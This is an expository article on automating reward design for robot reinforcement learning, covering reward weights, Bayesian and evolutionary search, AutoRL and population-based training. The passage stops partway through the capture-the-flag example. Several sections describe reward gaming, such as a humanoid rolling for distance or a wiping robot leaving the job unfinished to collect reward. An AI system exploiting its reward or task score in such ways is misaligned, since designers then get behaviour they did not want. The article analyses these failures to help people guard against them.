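# Automated search over reward weights and reward code in robot learning

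## Reward terms, weights and the two training loops

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A formula called the reward function scores the controller's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Roboticists use this method to train machines to walk, grasp things and turn objects in the hand. In robotics, the reward function is usually a weighted sum of several terms. Most often, a person has chosen the weights by guessing, training the robot, watching it and guessing again. Researchers have also built programs to automate the guessing. Some search over the weights, and others, since 2023, use a language model to write the whole reward function as code.

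The controller is a policy, a rule that takes in the state of the robot and its surroundings and outputs an action. Today the policy is nearly always a neural network. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, it took in the body's velocity, the positions and speeds of the joints, its own previous actions and 108 measurements of ground height, and output a target position for every joint. After each time step, the reward function returns one number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, though algorithms often count later rewards slightly less. Training changes the network to increase the expected return.

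Roboticists do most of this training in a simulator, because a real robot would fall over and break. A simulator is a program that computes how the robot's body moves under gravity, contact and motor force. It can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, and Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096. Simulated physics never quite matches real physics, so they gave each copy a different ground friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds. Varying the physics so that the policy also works on hardware is called domain randomization.

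### The weighted sum

Write s for the state and a for the action. The usual robot reward is then

R_w(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + … + wₙrₙ(s, a)

Each rᵢ is a reward term, a named quantity such as forward speed or motor torque, and wᵢ is its term weight. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms for ANYmal. The weights below are per second of simulated time and are negative for penalties.

| Reward term | What it measures | Weight |
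|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | Closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | +1 |
| Turn tracking | Closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | +0.5 |
| Vertical motion | Squared up-and-down speed of the body | −4 |
| Roll and pitch | Squared rate at which the body tips | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squared joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 |
| Torque | Squared joint torques | −0.00002 |
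| Action rate | Squared rate of change of the target joint positions | −0.25 |
| Collisions | Number of unwanted contacts, such as a knee on a step | −0.001 |
| Air time | Seconds each foot spends off the ground, less half a second | +2 |

The weights differ by a factor of 200,000, mostly because the terms have different units. If each of ANYmal's twelve joints exerts 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800 and the torque penalty is about 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for perfect speed tracking. A torque weight ten times larger would still look tiny, but the penalty would cancel nearly all of that reward. This isn't obvious from the formula, and the designer sees the effect only in how the robot moves after training.

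Rudin and colleagues found that their policy always settled on a trot, but often with a dragging leg or with the body held unreasonably high or low. They tuned the weights until the gait was suitable for the real robot. A heavier ANYmal with an arm on its back needed no further changes. They reduced the torque penalty for the much lighter Unitree A1, and the two-legged Cassie did not walk properly until they added a reward term for standing on one foot.

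Designers still work this way. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists separate weights for different Unitree robots. Speed tracking has a weight of 1.5 and turn tracking 0.75 on the small quadrupeds, while both are 1.0 on the H1 humanoid. The reward in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) includes penalties added after earlier failures. Under one policy, the robot hit its joint limits for a single time step, so the designers added a large penalty for hitting them. Under another, it scraped its calves along the ground when walking backwards, so they penalised contact with the thighs and calves.

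### Why designers do not reward the goal itself

Rewarding a robot only for doing its task, with no other terms, is simpler but tends to fail. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) explains why, using the example of a simulated humanoid that should travel as far or as fast as possible. First, the learner gets no useful signal until it happens to succeed or at least improve, which can take prohibitively long. In the extreme case, where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, an untrained policy may collect only zeros. Second, the robot can satisfy a simple metric in unintended ways. A humanoid rewarded for distance might run with its arms flailing or roll along the ground.

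So designers add terms that give feedback along the way, such as energy spent or how upright the torso is. This is called reward shaping, and its drawback is that a hint about how to do the task can conflict with the task itself. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, judged that 13 of 19 published driving rewards contained shaping. One penalised changing lanes, even though that can be the safe response to an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend shaping methods that are proven to leave the best policies unchanged, but a torque penalty like the one in the table has no such proof.

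Faust and colleagues describe the manual cycle that follows: start with a simple reward, train, look at the outcome, add a term or change a weight, and retrain until the agent behaves well. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system in which a language model writes the reward code, reports that 92% of practitioners design rewards by manual trial and error and that 89% call their own rewards sub-optimal. It cites a small survey from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which had 24 respondents, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year.

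The 92% is accurate, though the sample is small: 22 of 24 respondents said they had used trial and error. The 89% is less reliable. The questionnaire asked whether people had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, not how they rated their rewards, and it let them tick several answers. Of the 35 ticks, 31 were some form of yes, which is probably where the 89% comes from. Four people said no, which leaves 20 of 24, or 83%. Other answers in the survey matter more here. Seven respondents had caught the agent using a loophole in the reward and had changed the reward to close it. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, while 15 plotted a performance metric.

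### The reward design problem

To automate the cycle, someone has to say what makes one reward better than another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied the definition that later work builds on. They keep two functions apart. The reward is what the agent learns from. The fitness function F scores how well things turned out, and the agent never learns from it directly. Given a learning agent, a set of possible rewards and a range of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, the problem is to

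choose R to maximise F(A(R))

where A is the training algorithm and A(R) is the policy that comes out when A trains on R. Singh and colleagues applied F to the agent's whole history, early blunders included, while Ma and colleagues apply it to the policy. Papers variously call F the fitness function, the task metric or the true objective. Task score is the plainest name for it.

The definition does not require R to resemble F, and an example from Singh and colleagues shows why that helps. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. Rewards based only on fitness, which rewarded the agent just for being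 fed, did badly. Every reward that beat the best of these also penalized thirst. The best value for the penalty was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and performance fell off quickly on either side. Some rewards made being free of thirst so valuable that the agent seldom went thirsty but gained little fitness.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the longer journal version, describe the procedure as a search through a space of reward functions. They had evolution in mind, with natural selection as the search and an animal's lifetime as the learning. In robotics the same arrangement becomes two loops, one inside the other. Take a walking robot whose task score is the distance it covers:

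1. A proposer puts forward a candidate reward, for instance the nine weights in the table with the torque penalty halved. The proposer can be a statistical model, a rule that makes random changes or a language model.
2. The inner loop, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, trains a policy on that candidate. The reward stays fixed throughout.
3. The search runs the trained policy in the simulator and computes the task score. Faust and colleagues averaged it over 50 attempts.
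4. The proposer gets the result and puts forward another candidate. This outer loop goes on until the computing time runs out, and the candidate whose policy scored highest wins.

Only R changes the policy, so a policy that earns reward by rolling will keep rolling, however badly it scores on F. F ranks the candidates, so if F measures only distance, a ten-metre roll and a ten-metre walk rank equally. Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works well with one algorithm can fail with another, so the choice of R also depends on the algorithm A.

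In practice, a person writes the task score F. It may be a success count or a distance. It may also be the reference reward, the hand-tuned reward that comes with a benchmark environment. Faust and colleagues tried both kinds. A search that uses a reference reward as F still depends on hand-picked weights.

### What one evaluation costs

Measuring F for a reward requires training a policy on it first, so every candidate takes a full training run. The number of runs a project can carry out is its evaluation budget. Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents for a single search. They spread the work over 100 machines, and by their own formula the search still took ten times as long as ordinary training.

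Reward search was impractical for most people with the simulators of the 2010s. CPUs computed the physics and the rewards, graphics chips (GPUs) ran the neural network, and data moved between them at every step. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator, built at NVIDIA, that moved everything onto the GPU. Training a four-legged "ant" to run took 20 seconds, and training a humanoid took 4 minutes. The paper also repeated an experiment in which OpenAI had taught a robot hand to turn a cube. OpenAI's version took 30 hours on 384 sixteen-core machines and eight GPUs, while the Isaac Gym version reached similar performance in about an hour on one GPU.

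Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal in Isaac Gym in under 4 minutes for flat ground and under 20 minutes for rough ground. By their account, earlier work on comparable terrain took between 12 and 120 hours, and they said the faster training would allow automatic tuning, among other things. Training a thousand candidates one after another would take almost 14 years at 120 hours each, but about two weeks at 20 minutes each.

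Training times have kept falling. NVIDIA has since released a newer GPU framework, *Isaac Lab* (2025). In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Amazon's robotics group used a single consumer graphics card and strong domain randomization. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a humanoid to walk over rough terrain in 0.77 minutes on four data-centre GPUs. At that rate, a thousand candidates take about 13 hours, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to tune by hand, at least for walking in simulation.

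### Gaming

Gaming means scoring high on a measure through behaviour its designer did not want. Booth and colleagues asked experts to write rewards for a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid. One expert gave the agent a reward of 0.3 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

An outer loop would have caught that flaw. The task score in the grid is the number of steps on which the agent is fed, so a policy that only drinks scores zero, and the search would drop the reward and try another. This is the best argument for automation, because a person may miss a flaw in the formula, but the search would still reject a reward that leads to failure on the task in favor of one that does not.

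The argument assumes that F itself is hard to game, which may not hold for the humanoid. Faust and colleagues give rolling and flailing as reasons not to train directly on distance, but their outer loop then ranks policies by distance. This avoids the learning difficulty, since F is used only to compare trained policies. However, if some candidate reward produces a humanoid that rolls farther than the others walk, the search will pick it. A designer watching the video would not, and most respondents to Booth and colleagues' survey did check behavior by watching it. An automated search removes this check unless someone deliberately adds it back.

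Automating the choice of rewards may remove gaming, or it may shift the gaming from policies that exploit a reward to rewards that exploit the task score. The task score can rise in both cases, so telling them apart requires a held-out measure of behaviour, one not used to train the policy or choose its reward.

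## Bayesian and evolutionary search over numeric weights

Once a designer has chosen the reward terms, the outer loop has to find the weights w that give the highest task score F(A(R_w)). The designer can't write this score as a formula in w or compute its gradient. Each evaluation requires a full training run, and repeating the run with a different random seed will give a somewhat different score. Weight tuning is therefore a black-box optimisation problem, and engineers had methods for such problems long before anyone applied them to rewards.

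The search must score every candidate with the same task metric. The return each policy earns on its own reward cannot be used to rank candidates, because doubling all the weights doubles the return but may not change the behaviour. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent tuned a quadruped's reward weights over a series of experiments, reaching a lowest velocity error of 0.263. Raising the two tracking weights to 8 and 4 increased the total reward to 174, but the velocity error was worse, at 0.282.

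The obvious method is a grid search. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) tries every combination of a few speed weights and a few control-cost weights, which makes 25 candidates for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 30 for the two-legged Walker2d. The survival weight could stay at 1 because the training code normalised the rewards, so only the ratios between weights mattered. A grid is practical for two weights, but for ANYmal's nine, with one fixed at 1 and five values for each of the others, it would have 390,625 points and take about 15 years of training at 20 minutes each. Other methods try far fewer candidates and choose them more carefully.

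### Gaussian processes and expected improvement

Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate, a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores as draws from a joint normal distribution in which scores are strongly correlated for similar weights and almost uncorrelated for very different ones. For any untried weights w, it gives a mean μ as the predicted score and a standard deviation σ as the uncertainty.

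Suppose every score has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20 before any training, and the first candidate then scores 0.70. If we ignore noise, an untried candidate whose score has correlation ρ with the first now has a mean of 0.50 + 0.20ρ and a standard deviation of 0.20√(1 − ρ²). For a nearby candidate with ρ = 0.9, the mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.09. For a distant candidate with ρ = 0.1, they are 0.52 and 0.20, so the prediction has barely changed. With more observations, the same calculation uses matrices.

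The search then needs a rule for turning means and uncertainties into a choice. The most common rule is expected improvement. If f* is the best score so far,

EI(w) = E[max(0, f(w) − f*)] = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. If the best score so far is 0.70, a candidate A with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a z of 1 and an expected improvement of about 0.022. A candidate B with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has a z of −0.33 but a higher expected improvement, about 0.038, so the search tries B.

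The search picks B, even though A has an 84% chance of beating the record and B only 37%, because A is unlikely to beat it by much and B could beat it by a lot. If B falls short, the search has wasted one training run and still has its old best. A related rule scores each candidate by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of two, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.95, so this rule also picks B.

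A surrogate is of little use until it has some data, so these searches begin with random candidates, often dozens of them. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, consider this a drawback because a single evaluation can take hours on their tasks. The method still needs far fewer training runs than a large grid. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a physical ant robot for research, reports one sweep of 6,912 trained policies. For another learning algorithm, a Bayesian method chose the reward scale and the learning settings in 100 trials.

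### Mutation and early stopping

Evolutionary search does not use a model of the score. In its simplest form, it randomly changes a copy of a good candidate's weights, trains a policy with the new weights, and keeps them if the policy scores higher. The difficulty is choosing how large the changes should be.

Differential evolution sets the size of its mutations from the differences between candidates in the population. It picks three candidates a, b and c, forms a + s(b − c) for a fixed number s, and mixes the result with an existing candidate. The mixture replaces that candidate if it scores better. Once the candidates have similar torque weights but still differ in their speed weights, b − c is small for torque and large for speed, so mutations mostly change the speed weight.

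CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and stretches it along the directions that scored well. It uses only the ranking, so ranking errors can move the distribution towards worse candidates.

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a weighted sum of all the state and action variables to the standard rewards for Hopper, Ant and two other simulated tasks, and used CMA-ES to choose the weights. Testing 60 candidates in each of 100 generations required 6,000 training runs. To reduce computation, they started every run from the best policy of the previous generation and trained it for only 81,920 steps, compared with 30 million for the original policy.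 The search never converged, and they attributed this mainly to half-trained policies giving false rankings of the candidates.

The task score was the ordinary return, averaged over 25 versions of the simulator with altered mass, friction or gravity. On 100 new versions, the Hopper policies found by the search averaged 1,674, against 622 for policies trained only on the standard version. Usaratniwart and colleagues report that no gain was statistically significant after they corrected for eight comparisons. On Hopper and the pendulum task, the p-value was 0.0079 and the threshold was 0.00625. However, with five runs per method, this test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0079, which occurs only when every run of one method beats every run of the other. It is less clear that the new rewards caused the gain, because the search also picked the best of thousands of policies, and there was no control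 run with the reward unchanged.

Early stopping reduces the training needed per candidate. For example, nine candidates can each get a ninth of the normal training, the best three can continue to a third, and only the best of those is trained in full. The total is at most three full runs instead of nine. Hyperband repeats this with different amounts of training before the first cut, since nobody knows in advance how early is too early, and DEHB combines Hyperband with differential evolution. However, a good reward may start slowly and be discarded. Faust and colleagues found that some of their winning agents peaked only very late in training, and an early cut might have dropped them.

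### AutoRL

Researchers at Google used both Bayesian and evolutionary optimisers on rewards, under the name AutoRL. That name is now also commonly used for the whole field of automating reinforcement learning, as in the survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022).

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot with a laser range finder to drive through offices, either to reach a goal or to follow a line of waypoints. The reward for reaching a goal had six terms, including distance to the goal, collisions and clearance from obstacles, while the task score measured only whether the robot got there. For path following, the task score was the share of waypoints reached. They chose the weights with CMA-ES. Each search ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time, and the first 100 used random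 weights. They then searched over neural network sizes with the reward held fixed, because searching over everything at once would have made the search space too large. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days.

The task score was 0.90 for reaching a goal, compared with 0.54 with hand tuning, and 0.56 for following a path, compared with 0.26. The differences were smaller in three unfamiliar buildings, where the robot reached its goal 89% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the hand-tuned policy, and completed its path 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.3%. The gains of 26% and 23% in the paper's abstract are over conventional planners without learning.

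The hand-tuned policies also twirled, alternating between driving forwards and backwards even though the sensor could not see behind the robot. The AutoRL policies drove smoothly forwards. The task score did not measure smoothness, but the search probably favored it anyway because a robot that reverses blindly hits things and fails to reach its goal.

In the path-following search, Chiang and colleagues also tuned the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached. The task score depends on that distance, so a search could raise the score by choosing a larger distance. The search chose 37 centimetres for a robot 30 centimetres across, so it probably did not inflate the score this way, but a designer would do better to keep any number that defines the task score out of the search.

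Faust and colleagues then applied AutoRL to four standard tasks in the MuJoCo simulator: Ant, Walker2d, Humanoid and Humanoid Standup, in which the humanoid must get up off the ground. They kept each task's three or four standard reward terms, such as progress, control effort and survival, and searched over their weights. The algorithm selects candidates with Gaussian process bandits, which makes it a Bayesian method. It has no mutation step, although the paper's title refers to evolving rewards.

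Faust and colleagues compared tuning the reward weights with keeping the standard weights and tuning learning settings, such as the learning rate. They trained agents with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. With SAC, and with distance or height as the task score, tuning the weights scored higher on all four tasks. The advantage was fairly small on the simpler tasks, but the Humanoid agent travelled nearly six times as far, a 489% improvement. With PPO, tuning the weights did better on Walker2d and Humanoid, but not on Ant or Humanoid Standup.

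The 489% figure partly reflects how the comparison was set up. The standard Humanoid reward includes a bonus for survival and a penalty for effort, but the search ranked policies by distance alone. Tuning the weights can reduce the emphasis on survival in training, which tuning the learning rate can't do. When Faust and colleagues used the standard return as the task score, which removes most of this advantage, tuning the weights still did better on the same tasks, although some of the best policies moved oddly on video.

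The winning weights also differed between the two algorithms. For Humanoid, with distance as the task score, the weight on the impact penalty relative to the speed reward was nearly 12 times larger under PPO than under SAC. Either the algorithms need different rewards, or many settings work about equally well and each search happened to find one of them. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single winner per algorithm.

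### Tuning the weights and the learning settings together

Faust and colleagues left the learning settings at their defaults while they tuned the weights. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) argue that tuning either one properly requires tuning the other. They first tested how the two interact on LunarLander, in which a probe has to land quickly. They paired one weight with one learning setting at a time, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents for every combination, or 100,000 agents per pair. The best weight on the distance term varied considerably with the learning settings. Some ranges of workable weights ended abruptly, which is a problem for a Gaussian process because it usually predicts similar scores for similar weights.

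For the main experiments they used DEHB on LunarLander, Ant, Humanoid and Wipe, in which a simulated robot arm cleans a table with a sponge. Each search covered three to seven weights and a handful of learning settings, and its budget was equal to 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. They repeated every search five times and retrained each winner ten times. These are some of the median task scores, where lower is better for LunarLander and higher for the rest:

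| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Weights only | Learning settings only | Both, with random weights | Both, with DEHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 171 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,013 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,112 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 5,913 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 134 | 136 |

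Tuning both the reward weights and the learning settings was the best choice or close to it in every case. Tuning the weights alone helped a lot on Humanoid under SAC, little on Wipe and not at all on Ant. Faust and colleagues' finding that weights matter more than learning settings therefore does not hold in general.

In the random-weights column, DEHB chose the learning settings, but the weights were drawn at random. Surprisingly, the results are within about 6% of the full method in every row, and slightly better on LunarLander. With so few weights to tune, most of the benefit seems to come from trying different weights, and only a little from choosing them cleverly.

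The weights found by the search make sense. The default reward in Brax, the simulator for this Humanoid, puts a weight of 1.25 on distance and 5 on staying healthy, meaning able to go on walking. The best weights under PPO were 9.28 for distance and 2.82 for staying healthy. The default mostly rewarded the robot for not falling over, and the search shifted the emphasis towards walking.

The reference reward for Wipe is flawed because a policy that keeps its sponge on the table without finishing the job can collect more reward than one that cleans the table quickly. Tuning only the weights raised the task score from 101 to 108, while the same policies' score on the reference reward fell from 108 to 77. Automation removed some gaming in this case because the task score measured the dirt actually wiped. If Dierkes and colleagues had used the reference reward as the task score, the search would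 have favoured policies that leave the job unfinished.

A second task score subtracts the standard deviation across attempts from the mean. On Humanoid with SAC, selecting for this score reduced the typical variation from 12% to 1% without reducing distance.

### Bayesian optimisation under a constraint

A designer often cares about several outcomes but can't say how much of one to trade for another. The clearest account of how to handle this comes from outside robotics. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to choose the picture quality of videos on Facebook. Higher quality can make a video stall more often while it loads. Their reward combined quality, stall time and the number of stalls, with three weights and two exponents to set.

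Mao and colleagues maximised video quality on condition that stalls got no more than 5% worse than under Facebook's existing system, rather than combining the two outcomes into one task score. They modelled the outcomes with a Gaussian process, which they say fit very well because small changes to the reward led to small changes in the result. They used a version of expected improvement that allows for noise in the best score so far and multiplies each candidate's value by its chance of meeting the condition. In the earlier example, if B had a 50% chance of meeting a condition that A was certain to meet, B's value would drop from 0.038 to 0.019, and the search would try A.

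After 64 random settings, the search needed about three rounds to find the best available trade-offs, and a few settings beat the existing system on both quality and stalls. In a week-long live test with more than 30 million viewing sessions, a simplified version of the learned policy raised average video quality by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. The test evaluated the whole system rather than the weight search alone, since nobody ran the same test with hand-picked weights. People also watched for 0.2% longer, which is a held-out measure because neither the policy nor the search had used watch time.

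A roboticist could likewise maximise speed subject to a limit on falls or torso tilt. A tilt limit would rule out the rolling humanoid, but someone has to anticipate rolling, or at least decide to measure tilt, before the search begins.

### Legged robots

Recent work on legged robots has tended to apply these optimisers to something other than the reward, although the robots' long lists of reward weights seem well suited to them. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) used CMA-ES to fit the simulator's motor friction and torque limits to the real quadruped. The robot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second, with only minor changes to the reward weights. *Robust Humanoid Locomotion Using Trajectory Optimization and Sample-Efficient Learning* (2019) used Bayesian optimisation to set the cost weights of a humanoid's motion planner, without reinforcement learning.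 *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews the wider use of Bayesian optimisation in robotics. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adapts a quadruped's reward weights as it learns, without an outer search.

There is little evidence that Bayesian or evolutionary search can tune the full reward of a real walking robot. Usaratniwart and colleagues come closest, but they searched reward weights for the simulated Hopper and Ant and used no real robot.

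### Too many weights, or a missing term

The number of weights is probably part of the reason. *BarlowWalk* (2025), on a legged robot that adapts to terrain, lists 12, from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 20 for the height of the swinging foot. This spread makes even the search ranges hard to choose. Dierkes and colleagues sampled each weight uniformly from zero to the next power of ten above its default, with a minimum range of 0 to 1. Under that rule, only one draw in a million for the joint acceleration weight would fall below 0.000001. Searching on a logarithmic scale would solve this but still leave 12 dimensions to explore.

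Antonova, Rai and Atkeson (2016) point out in *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion* that Bayesian optimisation can get worse as dimensions are added. They tuned a 16-parameter walking controller in fewer than 100 trials by building features of healthy walking into the surrogate's measure of similarity, which in effect gave the search some of a human tuner's knowledge.

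*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimises each reward term independently. With five values for each of 12 weights, this would take 60 training runs, compared with 244 million for testing every combination. However, it can miss interactions between terms. For example, whether ANYmal's torque penalty is too heavy depends on the size of its speed reward.

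More computing power would help with all of this, but it wouldn't let a weight search add a missing term. As Li and colleagues note, changing the numbers in a reward doesn't change its structure. A search can drop a term by setting its weight to zero, and in LunarLander the best weight on tilting was mostly close to zero. But the two-legged Cassie needed a reward for standing on one foot, which no setting of the original weights would have provided, so every candidate in a weight search would have scored badly.

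Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, use a language model to write the reward terms and Bayesian optimisation to set the weights, because in their experiments the language model was worse at choosing numbers than a dedicated optimiser.

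## Population-based training: changing weights while the policy learns

Population-based training changes the reward weights during a training run, whereas Bayesian and evolutionary searches usually fix them for the whole run and start each new candidate with a fresh network. Several policies train in parallel, and periodically the weaker ones copy the networks of the stronger ones and continue training with slightly different reward weights. With enough hardware to train all the policies at once, the search takes about as long as training one policy.

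Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They used it mainly to tune training settings such as the learning rate, but on Atari games they also tuned the weight on a reward that the agent generated internally.

### The algorithm

In their reinforcement learning experiments it worked like this:

1. Start 10 to 80 learners, each with its own random network and randomly drawn settings.
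2. Train each learner for a stretch of between one and ten million steps.
3. Score each learner on its last ten attempts and rank the population.
4. If a learner is in the bottom 20%, pick a learner at random from the top 20% and copy over its network and its settings.
5. Multiply each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Go back to step 2. When training ends, keep the network with the highest score.

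The learners don't wait for each other, since each needs only the others' latest scores. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried variants of steps 4 and 5, such as drawing a completely new setting instead of nudging the old one.

Suppose five learners each train a robot to walk and differ only in the weight on an energy penalty. The task score is the distance walked. Each cell gives the weight and then the score at the end of the round. The numbers are invented.

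| Learner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50: 6 m | 0.50: 9 m | 0.50: 11 m |
| 2 | 1.00: 5 m | 1.00: 8 m | 1.00: 12 m |
| 3 | 2.00: 3 m | 2.00: 5 m | 2.00: 7 m |
| 4 | 3.00: 2 m | 3.00: 3 m | 0.72: 14 m |
| 5 | 4.00: 1 m | 0.60: 10 m | 0.60: 13 m |

After round 1, learner 5 is last, so it copies learner 1's network and reward weight of 0.50, then multiplies the weight by 1.2 to get 0.60. After round 2, learner 5 leads and learner 4 is last, so learner 4 copies learner 5 and multiplies the weight by 1.2 to get 0.72. After round 3, learner 3 copies learner 4 and draws a factor of 0.8, which lowers the weight to 0.58.

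The network that leads after round 3 has trained on a weight of 0.50, then 0.60, then 0.72. An ordinary outer loop would score the weight 0.72 by F(A(R_0.72)), with training starting from a random network. If A(θ, R) stands for training that starts from network θ, learner 4's score is instead

F(A(A(A(θ₀, R_0.50), R_0.60), R_0.72))

So the 14 metres do not show that 0.72 is a better weight than 1.00. Learner 4 inherited a network that could already walk 10 metres, while learner 2 had to reach that distance through its own training. Even with a poor weight, a learner with that head start would have scored well for a while.

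### A schedule instead of a setting

Population-based training produces a sequence of weights, which can succeed where every available fixed setting fails. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. The true score is 1.2 − (x² + y²), which is highest at x = y = 0, but two learners can only train on 1.2 − (h₁x² + h₂y²), where h₁ and h₂ are the weights. Both start at x = y = 0.9. With weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), one learner shrinks only x and the other only y, so each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. They reach the optimum when the weaker learner copies the stronger one's position every four steps and then changes its weights slightly. Most of the improvement came from the copying and only a little from the weight changes.

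In the real experiments, the method averaged 106% of human-level performance on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, compared with 93% for a random search using the same number of learners. Performance was lower when learners copied only the networks or only the settings. It was also lower when they trained with the final settings throughout, which suggests that changing the settings during training was itself useful.

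These schedules need not be smooth. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to language models, reports that the best lineage moved back and forth between quite different training regimes before settling on more cautious updates.

Reusing the schedule on a new robot may not work well. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) replayed schedules on freshly initialised networks and got similar results in image classification, but worse and less stable results in reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that in such cases it may be better to regard population-based training as a way to train a network than as a way to find hyperparameters. Part of the benefit comes from copying whichever learner happened to explore well, which a schedule of reward weights does not preserve. Population-based training therefore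 mainly produces a policy, unlike a Bayesian search, which produces a reward that someone else can train on.

### Quick gains

Frequent ranking, like early stopping, can discard a weight whose benefit would have appeared only later. In the walking example, a low penalty on body tilt might let a robot lunge forward and gain distance immediately, while a robot that first learns to balance falls behind and gets overwritten.

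*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) demonstrated the problem in image classification, where population-based training tuned the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate immediately raises accuracy, but good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of training. Population-based training lowered it almost from the start. Networks trained on the schedules it found reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

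Their remedy splits the population into groups. One group ranks its learners on current score, as usual. Extra workers copy the networks of a second group and train the copies further with the first group's best settings. The second group ranks its networks by how fast their copies improve from the point where the copies have the same score. If a copy clearly overtakes its rival in the first group, the copy's network replaces the rival's. This lets the second group keep a high learning rate that gives poor scores now but prepares a network to improve quickly later. The schedules found this way reached 76.5%. The method also beat the original on some simulated control tasks, but Dalibard and Jaderberg did not test it on reward weights.

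*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) varies how often different parts of the population evolve. Most of the projects that evolved reward weights took the simplest precaution, which is to let newly changed learners train for a while before ranking them again.

### Capture the flag

In the best-known case of evolved reward weights, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, as described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because its only feedback on the 4,500 actions in a game was the final result.

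The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. Each of the 30 agents had its own table of 13 rewards, one per event. The researchers fixed only the signs, positive for good events and negative for bad ones, and drew the initial sizes at random between 0.1 and 10. Each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise these internal rewards. The outer measure was the probability of winning, estimated with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

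From time to time the program compared an agent with another in the population. If the other agent's probability of winning reached a threshold of 70%, the losing agent copied its network, rewards and learning settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent had to play 1,000 more games before it could change again.

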